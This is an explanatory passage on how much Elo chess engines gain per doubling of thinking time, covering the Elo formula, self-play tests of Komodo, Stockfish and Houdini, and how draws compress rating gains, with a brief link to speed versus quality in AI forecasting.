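# Elo gained per doubling of thinking time in chess, as evidence on speed versus skill

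## Chess ratings, time controls, and the difference between speed and skill

Competitive chess players play against a clock, and rating systems turn their results into numbers, so chess is one of the few intellectual activities in which extra thinking time and underlying ability can be measured on the same scale. If a player gets twice as long to think while the opponent's time stays the same, the player's results improve. The gain per doubling is the size of that improvement in rating points. Programmers of chess engines (chess-playing programs) have long measured it to learn how much improvement to expect from faster hardware. People who write about artificial intelligence care about it because faster chips can speed up a program without changing how it thinks, and the chess figures are a rare measurement of what a thinker gains from speed alone.

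### The Elo scale

The ratings go back to Arpad Elo (1903–92), a physics professor and chess master whose system the international chess federation, FIDE, adopted in 1970. An Elo rating means little by itself. What matters is the difference between two ratings, which predicts the average score between the players, with a win counting 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If the stronger player is D points ahead, that player's expected score is

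1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For D = 100, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or 0.562, and the expected score is 1/1.562, or 64%. For D = 400, the power of ten is 0.1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or 91%. Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* expresses the same rule as odds, which are ten to one for a 400-point lead. The expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it is not the probability of winning. A player who scores 64% over 100 games may have won 64 and lost 36, or won 28 and drawn 72, and the formula treats the two records alike.

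Engine testers mostly use the formula in reverse. They play a long match and use the score S to compute the rating difference, D = 400 × log10(S/(1−S)). For human players, the federation adds K × (actual score − expected score) to the player's rating after each game. Under the regulations of FIDE (2023), K is 10 for anyone whose published rating has reached 2400. Such a player who draws with someone rated 100 points lower loses 10 × 0.14, or 1.4 points. FIDE takes expected scores from a table that Elo based on the normal curve, so it uses 92% for a 400-point gap where the formula gives 91%, but the difference doesn't matter here.

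The formula fits real games fairly well, but not perfectly. Berg checked it against about 2.1 million games between players rated 2000 or higher and found that White, who moves first, scores about four percentage points better than predicted, an advantage worth about 35 Elo. Matches cancel this by alternating colours. The errors at large rating gaps are a bigger problem. Weaker humans do slightly better against much stronger ones than the formula predicts, but in nearly 100,000 games between engines, Berg found that the favourite did better than predicted. A gap of several hundred points measured in one lopsided match is therefore less reliable than a small gap.

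Ratings also depend on the pool of players that produced them, so the 700-point gap between a 3500 on an engine list and a 2800 on the FIDE list is not a useful measure of the difference in strength. According to the FAQ for Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, Elo differences change with the time control and the choice of opponents, and rating Stockfish on the human scale is almost impossible because a human would first have to get at least a few draws and wins against it.

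### Time controls

A chess clock has two displays, and only one runs at a time. After moving, each player stops their own display and starts the opponent's. Under the FIDE Laws of Chess, a player whose time runs out loses, unless the opponent has no possible way to give checkmate. The time control is the amount of time each player gets. It often combines a starting allowance with an increment that the clock adds with every move, and chess players write the two with a plus sign. Engine testers give both in seconds, so "60+0.6" means 60 seconds for the game plus 0.6 seconds per move.

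FIDE compares time controls with different increments by adding 60 increments to the initial allowance, as if every game lasted 60 moves. *FIDE Blitz Time Controls* quotes the Laws, which define blitz as 10 minutes or less on that count. FIDE's *Appendix A. Rapid Chess* puts rapid between 10 and 60 minutes. Classical chess is slower. If either player is rated 2400 or more, each must have at least 120 minutes for the game to count towards a classical rating.

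The usual control for top-level blitz, 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move, comes to 5 minutes on this count. The 2025 World Rapid Championship's control, 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move (FIDE, 2025), comes to 25 minutes. Going from 5 minutes to 120 is a factor of 24, or about four and a half doublings, which covers most of the range in which strong humans play rated games. Engines play far faster, and at 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds a move, a standard setting for testing Stockfish, each side has 16 seconds for 60 moves.

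Doubling a time control means doubling both the base time and the increment. The gain per doubling is the Elo a player gains when only that player's time is doubled. If both players get more time, both play better, and the score between them may hardly change.

### Search and evaluation

An engine picks a move by combining search with evaluation. Evaluation scores a position without looking ahead from it, which Stockfish does with a small neural network. To search, the engine tries its own moves, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those, and evaluates the positions at the ends of these lines. It then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself, which is called minimax. It does this first to a depth of one half-move (one move by one side), then two, then three, until it has used the time it allotted to the move. Each position it examines is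 called a node.

The search tree grows quickly with depth. There are 20 legal moves at the start of a game and commonly 30 or 40 later on, so an engine that examined every move would reach a depth of only 8 or perhaps 10, by the FAQ's estimate, even at millions of positions per second. To search deeper, engines drop unpromising branches (pruning), search doubtful ones less deeply (reductions) and follow forcing lines such as checks further than the rest (extensions). At high depths, Stockfish 15.1 examines on average only about 1.5 moves per half-move. Because it is so selective, it sometimes overlooks a short forced mate that an exhaustive search would have found sooner.

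If each extra half-move of depth multiplies the work by b, then doubling the thinking time adds roughly log 2/log b half-moves. That is a fifth of a half-move when b = 30 and 1.7 half-moves when b = 1.5. A program that chooses well which moves to ignore therefore gains much more depth from the same extra time, though its search covers fewer moves at each level, and depths from different engines are not comparable.

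### Why twice the speed is twice the time

A processor that runs twice as fast examines in five seconds the same positions, in the same order, that the old one examined in ten, and it arrives at the same move. Doubling an engine's speed therefore has the same effect on its play as doubling its thinking time. On the forum TalkChess, Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, remarked that doubling the speed used to bring something like 70 Elo and now brings top engines almost nothing. Another member replied that "Doubling the speed is equivalent to doubling time control", and that anyone who thinks a doubling useless should be willing to halve the time repeatedly without loss. The equivalence is right, but the second claim does not follow from it, because the most recent doubling can be worth nothing even if all the earlier ones were worth a great deal.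 As other members said, that is bound to happen once an engine plays almost perfectly.

The first of two exceptions is memory. Engines store the positions they have analysed in a table to avoid repeating work, and they need a larger table as they visit more positions. For single-processor games, Stockfish's FAQ recommends 16 megabytes at 10+0.1, 64 at 60+0.6 and 192 at 180+1.8. A tester who lengthens the time control without enlarging the table will measure too small a gain.

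The other exception is pondering, or thinking on the opponent's time. Chessprogramming wiki's *Pondering* describes how an engine considers the opponent's likely moves while the opponent is thinking, and fills its table in advance. A faster processor gets more done during those periods, whereas a longer clock for one side doesn't extend them and gives the other side more time to ponder. Members in the thread *How much elo is pondering worth?* discussed a 750-game test in which pondering gained the engine Gaviota about 66 Elo, with wide error bars, and said that unrelated engines guess each other's replies correctly about 60% of the time. Robert Hyatt, a veteran chess programmer, reported in the same thread a time saving of about 30% over a much larger match. Engine testers usually switch pondering off. Human players can't switch it off, so extra clock time is never quite the same as extra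 speed for them.

Adding processors helps an engine less than an equal increase in speed, because the work has to be split up. The Stockfish test data in *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023) include a match between Stockfish on 8 threads (parallel streams of computation) at 10+0.1 and the same program on one thread at 80+0.8, so one side had eight times the threads and the other had eight times the time. The 8-thread side won 348 games, lost 995 and drew 2,104, a score of 40.6%, which the formula converts to a deficit of 66 Elo. Against one thread at the same short control, the 8-thread side was 327 Elo ahead. The extra threads therefore gave about 83% of the Elo gain that an eightfold speed-up would have given (327 out of 327 + 66).

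### Speed, skill and the price of one in the other

Speed is how many steps of thought a player completes in a given time, with the method of thinking unchanged. Skill is how well a player does with a fixed amount of thinking. Rewriting a chess engine's evaluation routine to return the same numbers in half the time makes the engine faster. Finding a more accurate evaluation, or a better rule for what to prune, makes it more skilful.

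The natural unit of thinking for engines is the node, since nodes per move do not depend on the hardware. But comparing two engines at equal nodes favors the one that does more computation per node. Stockfish evaluates a position in less than a microsecond on an ordinary processor, while Leela Chess Zero, a rival engine, runs a much larger network on graphics chips and does far more computation for each node.

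*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) discusses the same difficulty more generally, considering whether the faster of two programs that otherwise behave identically is more intelligent. Hutter had argued that extra computing power need not mean more intelligence, and recognizes that the same argument would apply to more efficient software. But many AI algorithms make better decisions the longer they run, so running them faster improves the decisions they reach by a given deadline. Hutter concludes that it is "non-trivial to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence". In chess, at least, the two can be separated well enough to measure, by varying the time given to a fixed program or by varying the program at a fixed time.

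They can also replace each other. An engine with a perfect evaluation would not need to search at all, and one that could search to the end of every game would need no evaluation beyond win, draw or loss. Real engines sit between these extremes, where a cruder judgement can be made up for by looking further ahead. How much further is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a weaker player is D points behind a stronger one when both have the same time, and that each doubling of the weaker player's time adds a constant g points. After n doublings the weaker player has gained n × g, and draws level when n = D/g. The factor of extra time needed is therefore

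2^(D/g)

A player rated 400 points above an opponent would score 91%. To close that gap, the weaker player needs eight doublings of thinking time, or 256 times as much, if g = 50. If g = 150, the weaker player needs only 2.67 doublings, or about 6 times as much. Against an opponent with 5 minutes on the clock, the weaker player would need 21 hours in the first case and about half an hour in the second.

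| Rating gap D | g = 50 | g = 100 | g = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 times | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 200 | 16 times | 4 times | 2.5 times |
| 400 | 256 times | 16 times | 6.3 times |
| 800 | 65,536 times | 256 times | 40 times |

Both ends of the table are plausible. Hyatt reported typical gains of 50 to 70 points per doubling, while in Stockfish's test data each 1% of extra speed added about 2.1 Elo at 10+0.1, or roughly 145 points per doubling. Because g is in the exponent, a modest error in measuring it produces a very large error in the factor, and that error grows with the gap.

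The value of g is also unlikely to be constant. In the same data, the figure for 1% of extra speed falls to about 1.4 Elo at 60+0.6, or roughly 100 points per doubling. When g shrinks as thinking time grows, the formula with the initial g underestimates the time needed to close a gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first doubling is worth 150 points and each later one is worth two thirds of the one before. Closing a 400-point gap then takes over 40 times the time, while the formula gives about 6 times. Since 150 + 100 + 67 + … never adds up to more than 450, no amount of extra time would let a player 500 points behind catch up.

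One can find the equivalent time odds directly, without the formula, by giving the weaker player more and more time until the score reaches 50%. An even score means equal strength under those conditions whatever the exact shape of the Elo curve, so the misfit that Berg found at large gaps does not affect the result.

### Fast minds and better minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction for artificial minds in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions of a speed superintelligence, which "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", and a quality superintelligence, which is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom also describes a third form, collective superintelligence, a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance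 far exceeds that of any existing system. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking better cakes and baking more cakes, respectively. The guide adds that a collective depends on work it can divide and must spend effort on communication between its parts, so a single fast mind should generally do at least as well. Stockfish's eight threads are a small example of this. Bostrom thinks the three forms are directly suited to different tasks, but that each could eventually build the others.

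The distinction still matters to people who forecast AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, calls internal processing speed a major advantage of digital minds "even under diminishing returns". The size of that advantage depends on how quickly the returns diminish, which can be measured in chess by how much extra speed a player needs to make up for a lack of skill. If a small speedup is enough, that would be some reason to expect a human-level mind running a thousand times faster to be much more capable as well. There would be some reason to expect mainly a quicker mind if the speedup must be large, or if each further gain in skill requires a larger speedup than the last.

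## Two engines given more and less time: Komodo 9.3 and Stockfish 8

The Elo an engine gains from doubling its thinking time shrinks as thinking time grows. In the largest test at long time controls, the engine Komodo 9.3 gained 144 Elo from a doubling when its games lasted seconds, and 51 when they lasted over an hour. Chess programmers have long estimated that doubling an engine's speed adds 50 to 70 Elo, which is about right for some engines at some time controls but not as a general rule.

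### The old rule

The first measurements came from Belle, a dedicated chess machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories in 1977. Thompson had Belle play against a copy of itself that looked one half-move further ahead. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists the results. In 1982, over depths of 3 to 8 half-moves, each extra half-move added an average of 246 Elo. A year later, Thompson and Condon played every depth from 4 to 9 against every other and got 217. They assumed that each extra half-move multiplied Belle's work by 5.5, which is about 2.46 doublings, so the two results come to 100 and 88 Elo per doubling.

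In *Computer Chess Strength*, a TalkChess thread, jack512 wrote that Thompson's published estimate was 100 points. Thompson gave the same figure in the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005). He added that the curve was asymptotic, but that Belle was on the steep part of it and one couldn't tell where it leveled off.

The range of 50 to 70 is harder to trace. Osterlund, in *Elo versus speed*, believed that it came from *How Computers Play Chess*, a 1991 book by David Levy and Monty Newborn, but did not own the book or know what data the range was based on. Levy and Newborn's usual method, as Heinz describes it, was to plot the best tournament performances of chess programs against the years they occurred. Programs and hardware both improved over those years, so if the range does come from such a plot, it doesn't measure the effect of speed alone.

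Self-play, in which an engine meets a copy of itself with more time or depth, isolates speed, but the early experiments used far too few games. Thompson played 20 games per match. If the deeper version scores 16 out of 20, the Elo formula gives a gain of 241 points, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to about 420. Two other early experiments varied time or speed directly and found gains per doubling of 156 points for the program TechMate and 109 for Zugzwang. The Zugzwang experiment used 50 games per match and showed no sign of the gain shrinking over nine doublings. Heinz reanalysed all of these experiments, concluded that none gave a reliable figure, and conjectured that detecting a shrinking gain takes at least 1,000 games per match.

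Through the 1990s, researchers disputed whether the gain shrank at all. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) noted that a chess program searching one half-move deeper than its opponent kept scoring roughly 80% as search depth increased, while in Othello and checkers each further half-move brought less. They argued that chess has diminishing returns too, but that the programs' frequent errors and long self-play games hide them. That is plausible, since a weak player makes many mistakes in a long game, which gives a slightly deeper searcher plenty of chances to punish one. Heinz was not persuaded that the evidence met statistical standards, and ran a bigger experiment.

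The seven matches used Fritz 6, a strong commercial engine, and had 1,050 to 3,000 games each. Searching 6 half-moves instead of 5 gained 159 Elo, and searching 7 instead of 6 gained 169. The gain then fell with each further half-move, to 137, 118, 112, 101 and finally 84 for searching 12 instead of 11. Heinz could say with 95% confidence that the advantage was smaller at depths 9 to 12 than at depths 6 to 8, but not by how much. These are gains per half-move, and converting them into gains per doubling requires knowing how much longer Fritz took at each depth.

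### Komodo 9.3

In 2016 fastgm published a test that varied thinking time directly, in another TalkChess thread, *Doubling of time control*. Komodo 9.3 played itself on one processor core, with one side getting twice as much time as the other. Each match had 3,000 games, with each side playing 1,500 opening positions once as White and once as Black. Pondering was off, and every game was played to its natural end, though testers often stop games early to save time. In the first match, one side had 20 seconds plus 0.2 seconds a move, and the other had 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds a move. In each later match, both sides had twice as long as in the one before.

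| Time control of the slower side | Seconds per move | Average depth (half-moves) | Gain from the doubling | Total gain over 10+0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20+0.2 | 0.40 | 17.4 | 144 | 144 |
| 40+0.4 | 0.79 | 19.1 | 133 | 277 |
| 80+0.8 | 1.57 | 20.7 | 112 | 389 |
| 160+1.6 | 3.16 | 22.5 | 101 | 490 |
| 320+3.2 | 6.26 | 24.3 | 93 | 583 |
| 640+6.4 | 12.56 | 26.3 | 73 | 656 |
| 1280+12.8 | 24.82 | 28.1 | 59 | 715 |
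| 2560+25.6 | 49.79 | 29.9 | 51 | 766 |

The table that fastgm compiled from the game files lists the last match as 2560+25.6 against 1280+12.8. A later post in the thread labels it 5120+51.2 against 2560+25.6, which is one doubling too high. The legend of fastgm's table wrongly gives the time per move in centiseconds. The unit must be seconds, because at 10+0.1 the engine used 14 hours and 20 minutes for 256,342 moves, or 0.20 seconds each. The last match alone took about 5,700 hours of engine time, which explains why so few people have run tests like this.

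The first eightfold increase in time, from 10+0.1 to 80+0.8, was worth 389 Elo points, while the last, from 320+3.2 to 2560+25.6, was worth 183. If all eight doublings had been worth as much as the first, the total gain would have been 1,152 points instead of 766.

With 3,000 games per step, the sampling error is at most about 14 points either way, and less when many games are drawn. Neighbouring steps such as 59 and 51 could therefore be equal, but the fall from 144 to 51 is far larger than the error. The 766-point total is a little less certain than the steps, because it is a sum over eight close matches and fastgm never played the slowest version against the fastest. A 766-point difference in a single match would mean a score of almost 99%, and the Elo formula fits engine games badly at such extreme scores.

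A copy of Komodo 100 Elo points behind its opponent would need about 1.6 times as much thinking time to catch up at 10+0.1, but nearly four times as much at 640+6.4.

### Where the curve might end

A member of the thread who posts as Ajedrecista fitted a curve to the eight totals. The method was to convert each total into the score that the Elo formula would predict against the 10+0.1 version, and then to fit a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve that levels off:

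score after n doublings = α × exp(−β × exp(−γn))

Here α is the score at which the curve levels off. The fit gave α = 0.9931, β = 0.665 and γ = 0.641. A score of 99.31% corresponds to 863 Elo, so on this curve Komodo could never gain more than about 100 points beyond the 766 it had already gained. The next four doublings would add 33, 20, 11 and 7 points. (The labels in that post are again one doubling too high, and the 33 points belong to the step from 2560+25.6 to 5120+51.2.)

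Later in *Doubling of time control*, Kurt Lanc rewrote the curve as a formula in seconds and used it to compare ordinary time controls. By this formula, Komodo would lose 64 Elo points relative to 40 moves in two and a half hours when playing at 30 minutes a game, 249 at five minutes and 488 at one minute, each with a small increment. The slowest of these time controls is more than one doubling longer than any that fastgm measured.

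The ceiling is much less reliable than the data. Ajedrecista calculated α separately from each of the eight totals and averaged the results, without allowing for error bars. Near a score of 100%, small changes in score also correspond to very large changes in Elo, so raising α from 99.31% to 99.9% would raise the ceiling from 863 to 1,200. Other curves that fit the same eight numbers give quite different forecasts. On average, each of Komodo's gains was about 86% of the one before. If that ratio continued, the ninth doubling would add 44 points, and all future doublings, including the ninth, would add about 320 in total.

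Estimates of where engines stop gaining have varied widely. Kai Laskos, who has run many tests of this kind, placed Komodo's slowest version at about 3260 on CCRL, a public rating list for engines, which would put the Gompertz ceiling near 3360. Laskos's own forecast in the thread was that Komodo would stop gaining at 3700 to 3800. A few years earlier, in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos had fitted a curve to the engine Houdini 3 and arrived at about 4870 for unlimited time, some 1,700 points above Houdini's rating. Ajedrecista then added up the gains from 50 million doublings, using Laskos's rule of thumb for the same data, and got about 1,400 points. By November 2020 the engine Stockfish 12, running on eight processors, had reached about 3700 on the CCRL blitz list. That doesn't refute a ceiling for Komodo, since a better program can have a higher one. But Laskos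 withdrew the general claims about limits and gains per doubling, on the grounds that they depend on the openings, the opponents and the rating model.

In the Houdini thread, Hyatt thought that the returns keep diminishing but don't reach zero at any practical speed. That is a safer reading of the data than any of the ceilings.

### Stockfish 8 and Houdini 3

Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, reduced an engine's thinking time to find out how well a modern engine would have played on old computers, and so how much of the progress in computer chess came from software. CCRL rated Stockfish 8 at 3302 when it had 15 minutes for 40 moves on an old Athlon processor, or about 17.5 million nodes per move. On a machine ten times as fast, the engine needs only 90 seconds for 40 moves to examine the same number. Hippke played Stockfish 8 with 90 seconds against Stockfish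 8 with 45, and kept halving the time. After twelve halvings, the engine had about 4,300 nodes per move and its calculated rating had dropped to 1903.

Laskos had done much the same with Houdini 3 in 2013, fixing the number of nodes per move instead of the time. The first six Houdini matches had 5,000 games each, the next three had about 2,000 each, and the last three had about 1,000 each. Both series are measured in nodes, so they can be compared.

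| Nodes per move, before and after doubling (approximate) | Houdini 3 | Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | – |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 280 | 335 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 | 201 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 | 277 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 | 86 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 156 | 175 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 | 53 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 134 | 67 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 | 108 |
| 1 to 2 million | 93 | 35 |
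| 2 to 4 million | 79 | 28 |
| 4 to 8 million | 78 | 20 |
| 8 to 17 million | – | 14 |

Houdini's gains never rise from one doubling to the next. Stockfish's fall overall, but unevenly, and any single step is weak evidence. At the longest thinking times, Hippke played only 100 games per match. A gain of 14 points is a score of 52 to 48, and the 95% margin for a match of that length is roughly 30 to 70 Elo either way, depending on the number of draws. Taken alone, the last doubling could have added nothing, or nearly as much as Komodo's last. Even the average of the last four doublings, 24 points per doubling, has a margin of 15 to 35 points either way.

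At shorter thinking times, Hippke raised the number of games to 1,000, which reduces the margin of error to about 30 points at most. The Elo gain per doubling still goes from 175 to 86 to 277, so chance can't be the whole explanation. Timing may be part of it. Twelve halvings of 90 seconds leave 22 milliseconds for 40 moves, and if the clock still limited the engine at that point, a delay of a fraction of a millisecond per move would have used up a good part of its time.

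Adding up several steps removes most of this noise. Between 4,000 and 1 million nodes per move, Houdini gained 1,445 points and Stockfish 1,302, which is quite close for two unrelated programs over eight doublings. Between 1 and 8 million nodes, Houdini gained 250 and Stockfish 83. That gap is unlikely to be luck, but its exact size depends on the 100-game matches.

All these series are self-play, which can mislead about how an engine would do against other engines. In the thread that Osterlund started, the programmer of the engine Diep described a pruning rule that let Diep search two half-moves deeper. The version with the rule beat the version without it, but the version without it did significantly better against other engines. Extra depth may be worth more against an opponent that evaluates every position the same way, because the deeper side then finds everything the other side finds,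 and a bit more.

Tests against other engines suggest that self-play exaggerates the gain somewhat but doesn't cause the decline with each doubling. Kaufman, in *Elo points gain from doubling time*, discussed a test in which Laskos gave Komodo 5 between half a second and four seconds a move against Houdini 3, which always had one second. Komodo gained 107, 93 and 81 Elo points from the three successive doublings. Komodo 9.3 gained somewhat more in self-play at similar speeds, between 101 and 133 points per doubling, but it was four versions newer and ran on different hardware.

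Larry Kaufman, who worked on Komodo, made another check without playing new games. Each version of Komodo had 32-bit and 64-bit forms that played the same chess, but the 64-bit form ran almost exactly twice as fast. CCRL had rated both against its usual mixture of opponents. As quoted in *Elo points gain from doubling time*, the faster form was about 90 Elo points ahead at blitz and 71 ahead at 40 moves in 40 minutes, where the lead was between 62 and 82 for all seven rated versions. Allowing for the older hardware, Kaufman's two figures correspond roughly to Komodo 9.3's gains of 101 and 59. The gain shrinks with more thinking time in both sets of figures, but less so in the CCRL ratings.

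### Why engines differ

Osterlund's test is the clearest evidence that the gain depends on the program, because three engines played under identical conditions. Stockfish, Crafty and Osterlund's own Texel each played with 6, 12 and 24 seconds for 60 moves, in a tournament of 14,976 games. Going from 6 to 12 seconds gained Stockfish 182 Elo points, Texel 178 and Crafty 146. Going from 12 to 24 seconds gained Stockfish 144, Texel 148 and Crafty 106. The ratings had margins of error of 10 to 14 points, which are too small to explain Crafty's lower gains.

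One reason is that engines differ in how many moves they ignore. Ed Schröder, another veteran programmer, pointed out in the same thread that the old rule dates from a time when each extra half-move multiplied the work by about 4, while the factor for newer engines was 1.5 to 2. Doubling the time therefore lets an older engine search about 0.5 half-moves deeper, and a newer one 1 to 1.7 half-moves deeper.

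Programmers also tune their engines for a particular range of speeds. Hippke explained the difference between Stockfish and Houdini by saying that programmers want to win competitions, where games are fairly long, but test mostly in very fast games because they need thousands of them. Hippke offered this as an impression of the computer chess community and suggested asking a Stockfish developer. Competition games and test games both involve millions of nodes per move. Nobody tunes an engine to play well with 4,000, so some of the huge gains at the bottom of the table may come from running engines in conditions they weren't designed for.

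The Elo gained per doubling also depends on the starting time control, so two correct measurements of the same engine can differ by a factor of two. Kaufman's rule of thumb was that 1% more speed is worth two Elo in games of a few seconds and about one Elo at 5 minutes plus 3 seconds a move. A doubling is about 70 successive increases of 1%, so it would be worth about 140 Elo in the very fast games and about 70 in the slower ones.

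### Why deeper search yields less

The usual explanation is that the search tree grows exponentially with depth, so depth grows only with the logarithm of time. In fastgm's test, Komodo needed 0.2 extra seconds per move to look about two half-moves further ahead at the fast end, and 25 extra seconds at the slow end.

This explains why each extra second adds less Elo, but not why each doubling does. Each doubling from 10+0.1 to 2560+25.6 let Komodo search about the same amount deeper, between 1.65 and 1.95 half-moves, but each extra half-move added less Elo. In the first match, the side with more time searched 1.96 half-moves deeper and gained 144 Elo, or 73 per half-move. In the last, it searched 1.91 half-moves deeper and gained 51 Elo, or 27 per half-move.

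Searching deeper can help an engine only if it changes the move the engine chooses, and in many positions it doesn't. If there is only one way to recapture a queen, an engine finds it at once and will still choose it after an hour. Other positions contain a trap or a combination, which the engine handles correctly once it searches deep enough to reach the decisive move. An engine that already searches 15 half-moves ahead has found nearly all the short combinations, so searching 17 ahead helps only where something decisive happens at the sixteenth or seventeenth half-move.

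Researchers have tried to observe this directly by having an engine search a fixed set of positions to increasing depths and recording how often its chosen move changes. Newborn introduced the method in 1985 with Belle and 447 positions, assuming that a move chosen after a deeper search is usually better, and the results closely matched Thompson's self-play figures. But Heinz relates that when Hyatt and Newborn ran Crafty to 14 half-moves in 1997, its chosen move still changed in 15% to 17% of positions at each new depth from 9 onwards, with hardly any decline. The move chosen by Heinz's own program, DarkThought, still changed about 15% of the time at a depth of 16.

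In 2005 Steenhuisen ran Crafty deeper, to 18 half-moves on 4,500 opening positions and to 20 on others, and found that the chance of a new best move falls as the search gets deeper. Guid and Bratko, working with more than 40,000 positions, treated diminishing returns as established and studied what else influences them. In a count for the engine Rebel, the rate of new best moves was below 2% from 16 half-moves on, compared with 15% for DarkThought, so the speed of the decline evidently varies a lot between programs.

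Engines changing their chosen move less often can't be the only cause, though. Fritz's gain per extra half-move of depth dropped from 112 to 84 Elo points between depths of 9 and 12, where Crafty's rate of new best moves was almost flat. They are different programs, but if both results apply to the same engine, the later changes must also be worth less. This is plausible because an engine that drops a losing move for a sound one at a depth of 6 saves half a point or more, whereas one that switches at a depth of 25 is often choosing between two moves that lead to the same result. As play gets closer to perfect, more of the remaining decisions are like this, and more games end in draws, which also compresses the rating differences.

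An engine that prunes heavily also searches the extra half-moves less fully. Laskos described the search tree as bushy at low depths and sparse at high ones, so a search to a nominal depth of 30 examines only a few lines that far. In the thread that jack512 began, Hyatt estimated that a further half-move was worth only about 50 Elo in modern engines, compared with more than 200 for Belle, but that it often required less than double the time.

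Deeper search doesn't fix some mistakes. Diep's programmer recalled the engine Jonny at the 2011 world championship, where it ran on more than 800 processor cores and looked up to 40 half-moves ahead. It still lost a game after castling on the wrong side. In the programmer's view, the evaluation should handle that kind of misjudgement, and Diep's own evaluation had needed a fix for it. One lost game proves little, and 800 cores are worth much less than 800 times the speed. An old experiment offers equally weak evidence in the same direction. The makers of the chess machine Hitech removed some of its chess knowledge to create a version called Lotech, and found that Lotech gained 232 points per extra half-move where Hitech gained 195. With 16 games per match, that difference could easily be chance, but it is what one would expect if search and knowledge partly overlap, so that a program with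 less knowledge gains more from search.

The old rule survived surprisingly long. One forum member found it stunning that a doubling was still worth 70 points or more when engines had become 1,000 points stronger. Each extra half-move of search depth had become worth less, but each doubling added more depth, and the two changes roughly cancelled. With a branching factor of 4, a doubling adds half a half-move, so a gain of 50 to 70 points per doubling means 100 to 140 points per half-move. Komodo, at the slow end of its range, gained only about 30 points per half-move but searched almost two half-moves deeper with each doubling.

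## Draws, opening positions and whether the shrinking gain is real

Part of the fall in an engine's gain per doubling may come from the way Elo treats draws rather than from the engine's moves. Two engines that play well from a balanced position will usually draw, even if one plays better than the other. Each draw pulls the score towards 50%, which shrinks the Elo difference because it depends only on the score. H. G. Muller, a TalkChess moderator, raised this objection in the thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time* ("uP" means microprocessor). He suggested that a player who is good enough may be able to hold even a far stronger opponent to a draw.

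Dann Corbit had a similar complaint about fastgm's Komodo test. A move chosen after an hour is clearly better than one chosen after a second, so Corbit concluded that the shrinking gains proved a flaw in the Elo model. But Komodo gained Elo from every doubling in that test, which is consistent with longer thinking producing better moves. Corbit's comparison doesn't show how much each doubling improved them.

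In a made-up example, the side with twice the time always wins four games for every one it loses, and only the number of draws changes.

| Wins | Losses | Draws | Score | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 160 | 200 | 74% | 182 |
| 400 | 100 | 500 | 65% | 108 |
| 160 | 40 | 800 | 56% | 42 |
| 40 | 10 | 950 | 51.5% | 10 |

From the first row to the third, the Elo difference falls by 77%, which is more than Komodo's gain fell over its whole test. If d is the share of draws and w is the share of decisive games that the stronger side wins, then

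score − ½ = (1 − d) × (w − ½)

For small gaps, the Elo difference is roughly 695 × (score − ½), so halving the number of decisive games halves the difference.

Draws become more common as play improves. rebel13.nl's *Experiments* counted them in the games behind the CCRL rating lists. Among engines in the 3300 category, 64.6% of games were drawn at 40 moves in 4 minutes, and 74.9% with ten times as long. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020), a program that had taught itself chess played thousands of games against itself and drew more often at one minute a move than at one second. These results fit the widespread belief that chess is a draw with best play.

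In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may usually consult engines, top players draw about 95% of their games. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) describes how ratings at that level stagnated under Elo. In 2023 the international correspondence federation switched to Glickman's system, which, unlike Elo, includes a draw probability that depends on the players' strength. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) works out the model of draws that Elo implies and confirms that Elo still gives a correct expected score, but that score does not measure how good the moves are.

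### Leaving the draws out

The simplest correction is to ignore draws and compute 400 × log10(wins/losses). Adam Hair did this for the engine Gaviota in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time*, using matches in which one side examined twice as many nodes per move as the other. The gain fell from 194 points at 2,000 nodes to 124 at 128,000 with draws counted, but only from 265 to 245 without them. These figures imply that draws rose from about 21% of games to about 44%.

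Neighbouring results in Hair's list differ by up to 18 points, so averages are more reliable. Between the five smallest node counts and the five largest, the average gain fell by 31% with draws counted and by 9% without them. Hair called the decline an artefact, which is nearly right for Gaviota at these speeds. However, a fast engine searches 128,000 nodes in a fraction of a second.

Laskos published the wins, losses and draws for each Houdini 3 match, so the same correction is possible for those matches, which allowed much more thinking per move.

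| Nodes per move, before and after doubling | Draws | Gain with draws | Gain without draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 16% | 303 | 416 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 33% | 179 | 305 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 43% | 136 | 268 |
| 1 to 2 million | 57% | 93 | 247 |
| 8 to 16 million | 67% | 68 | 234 |

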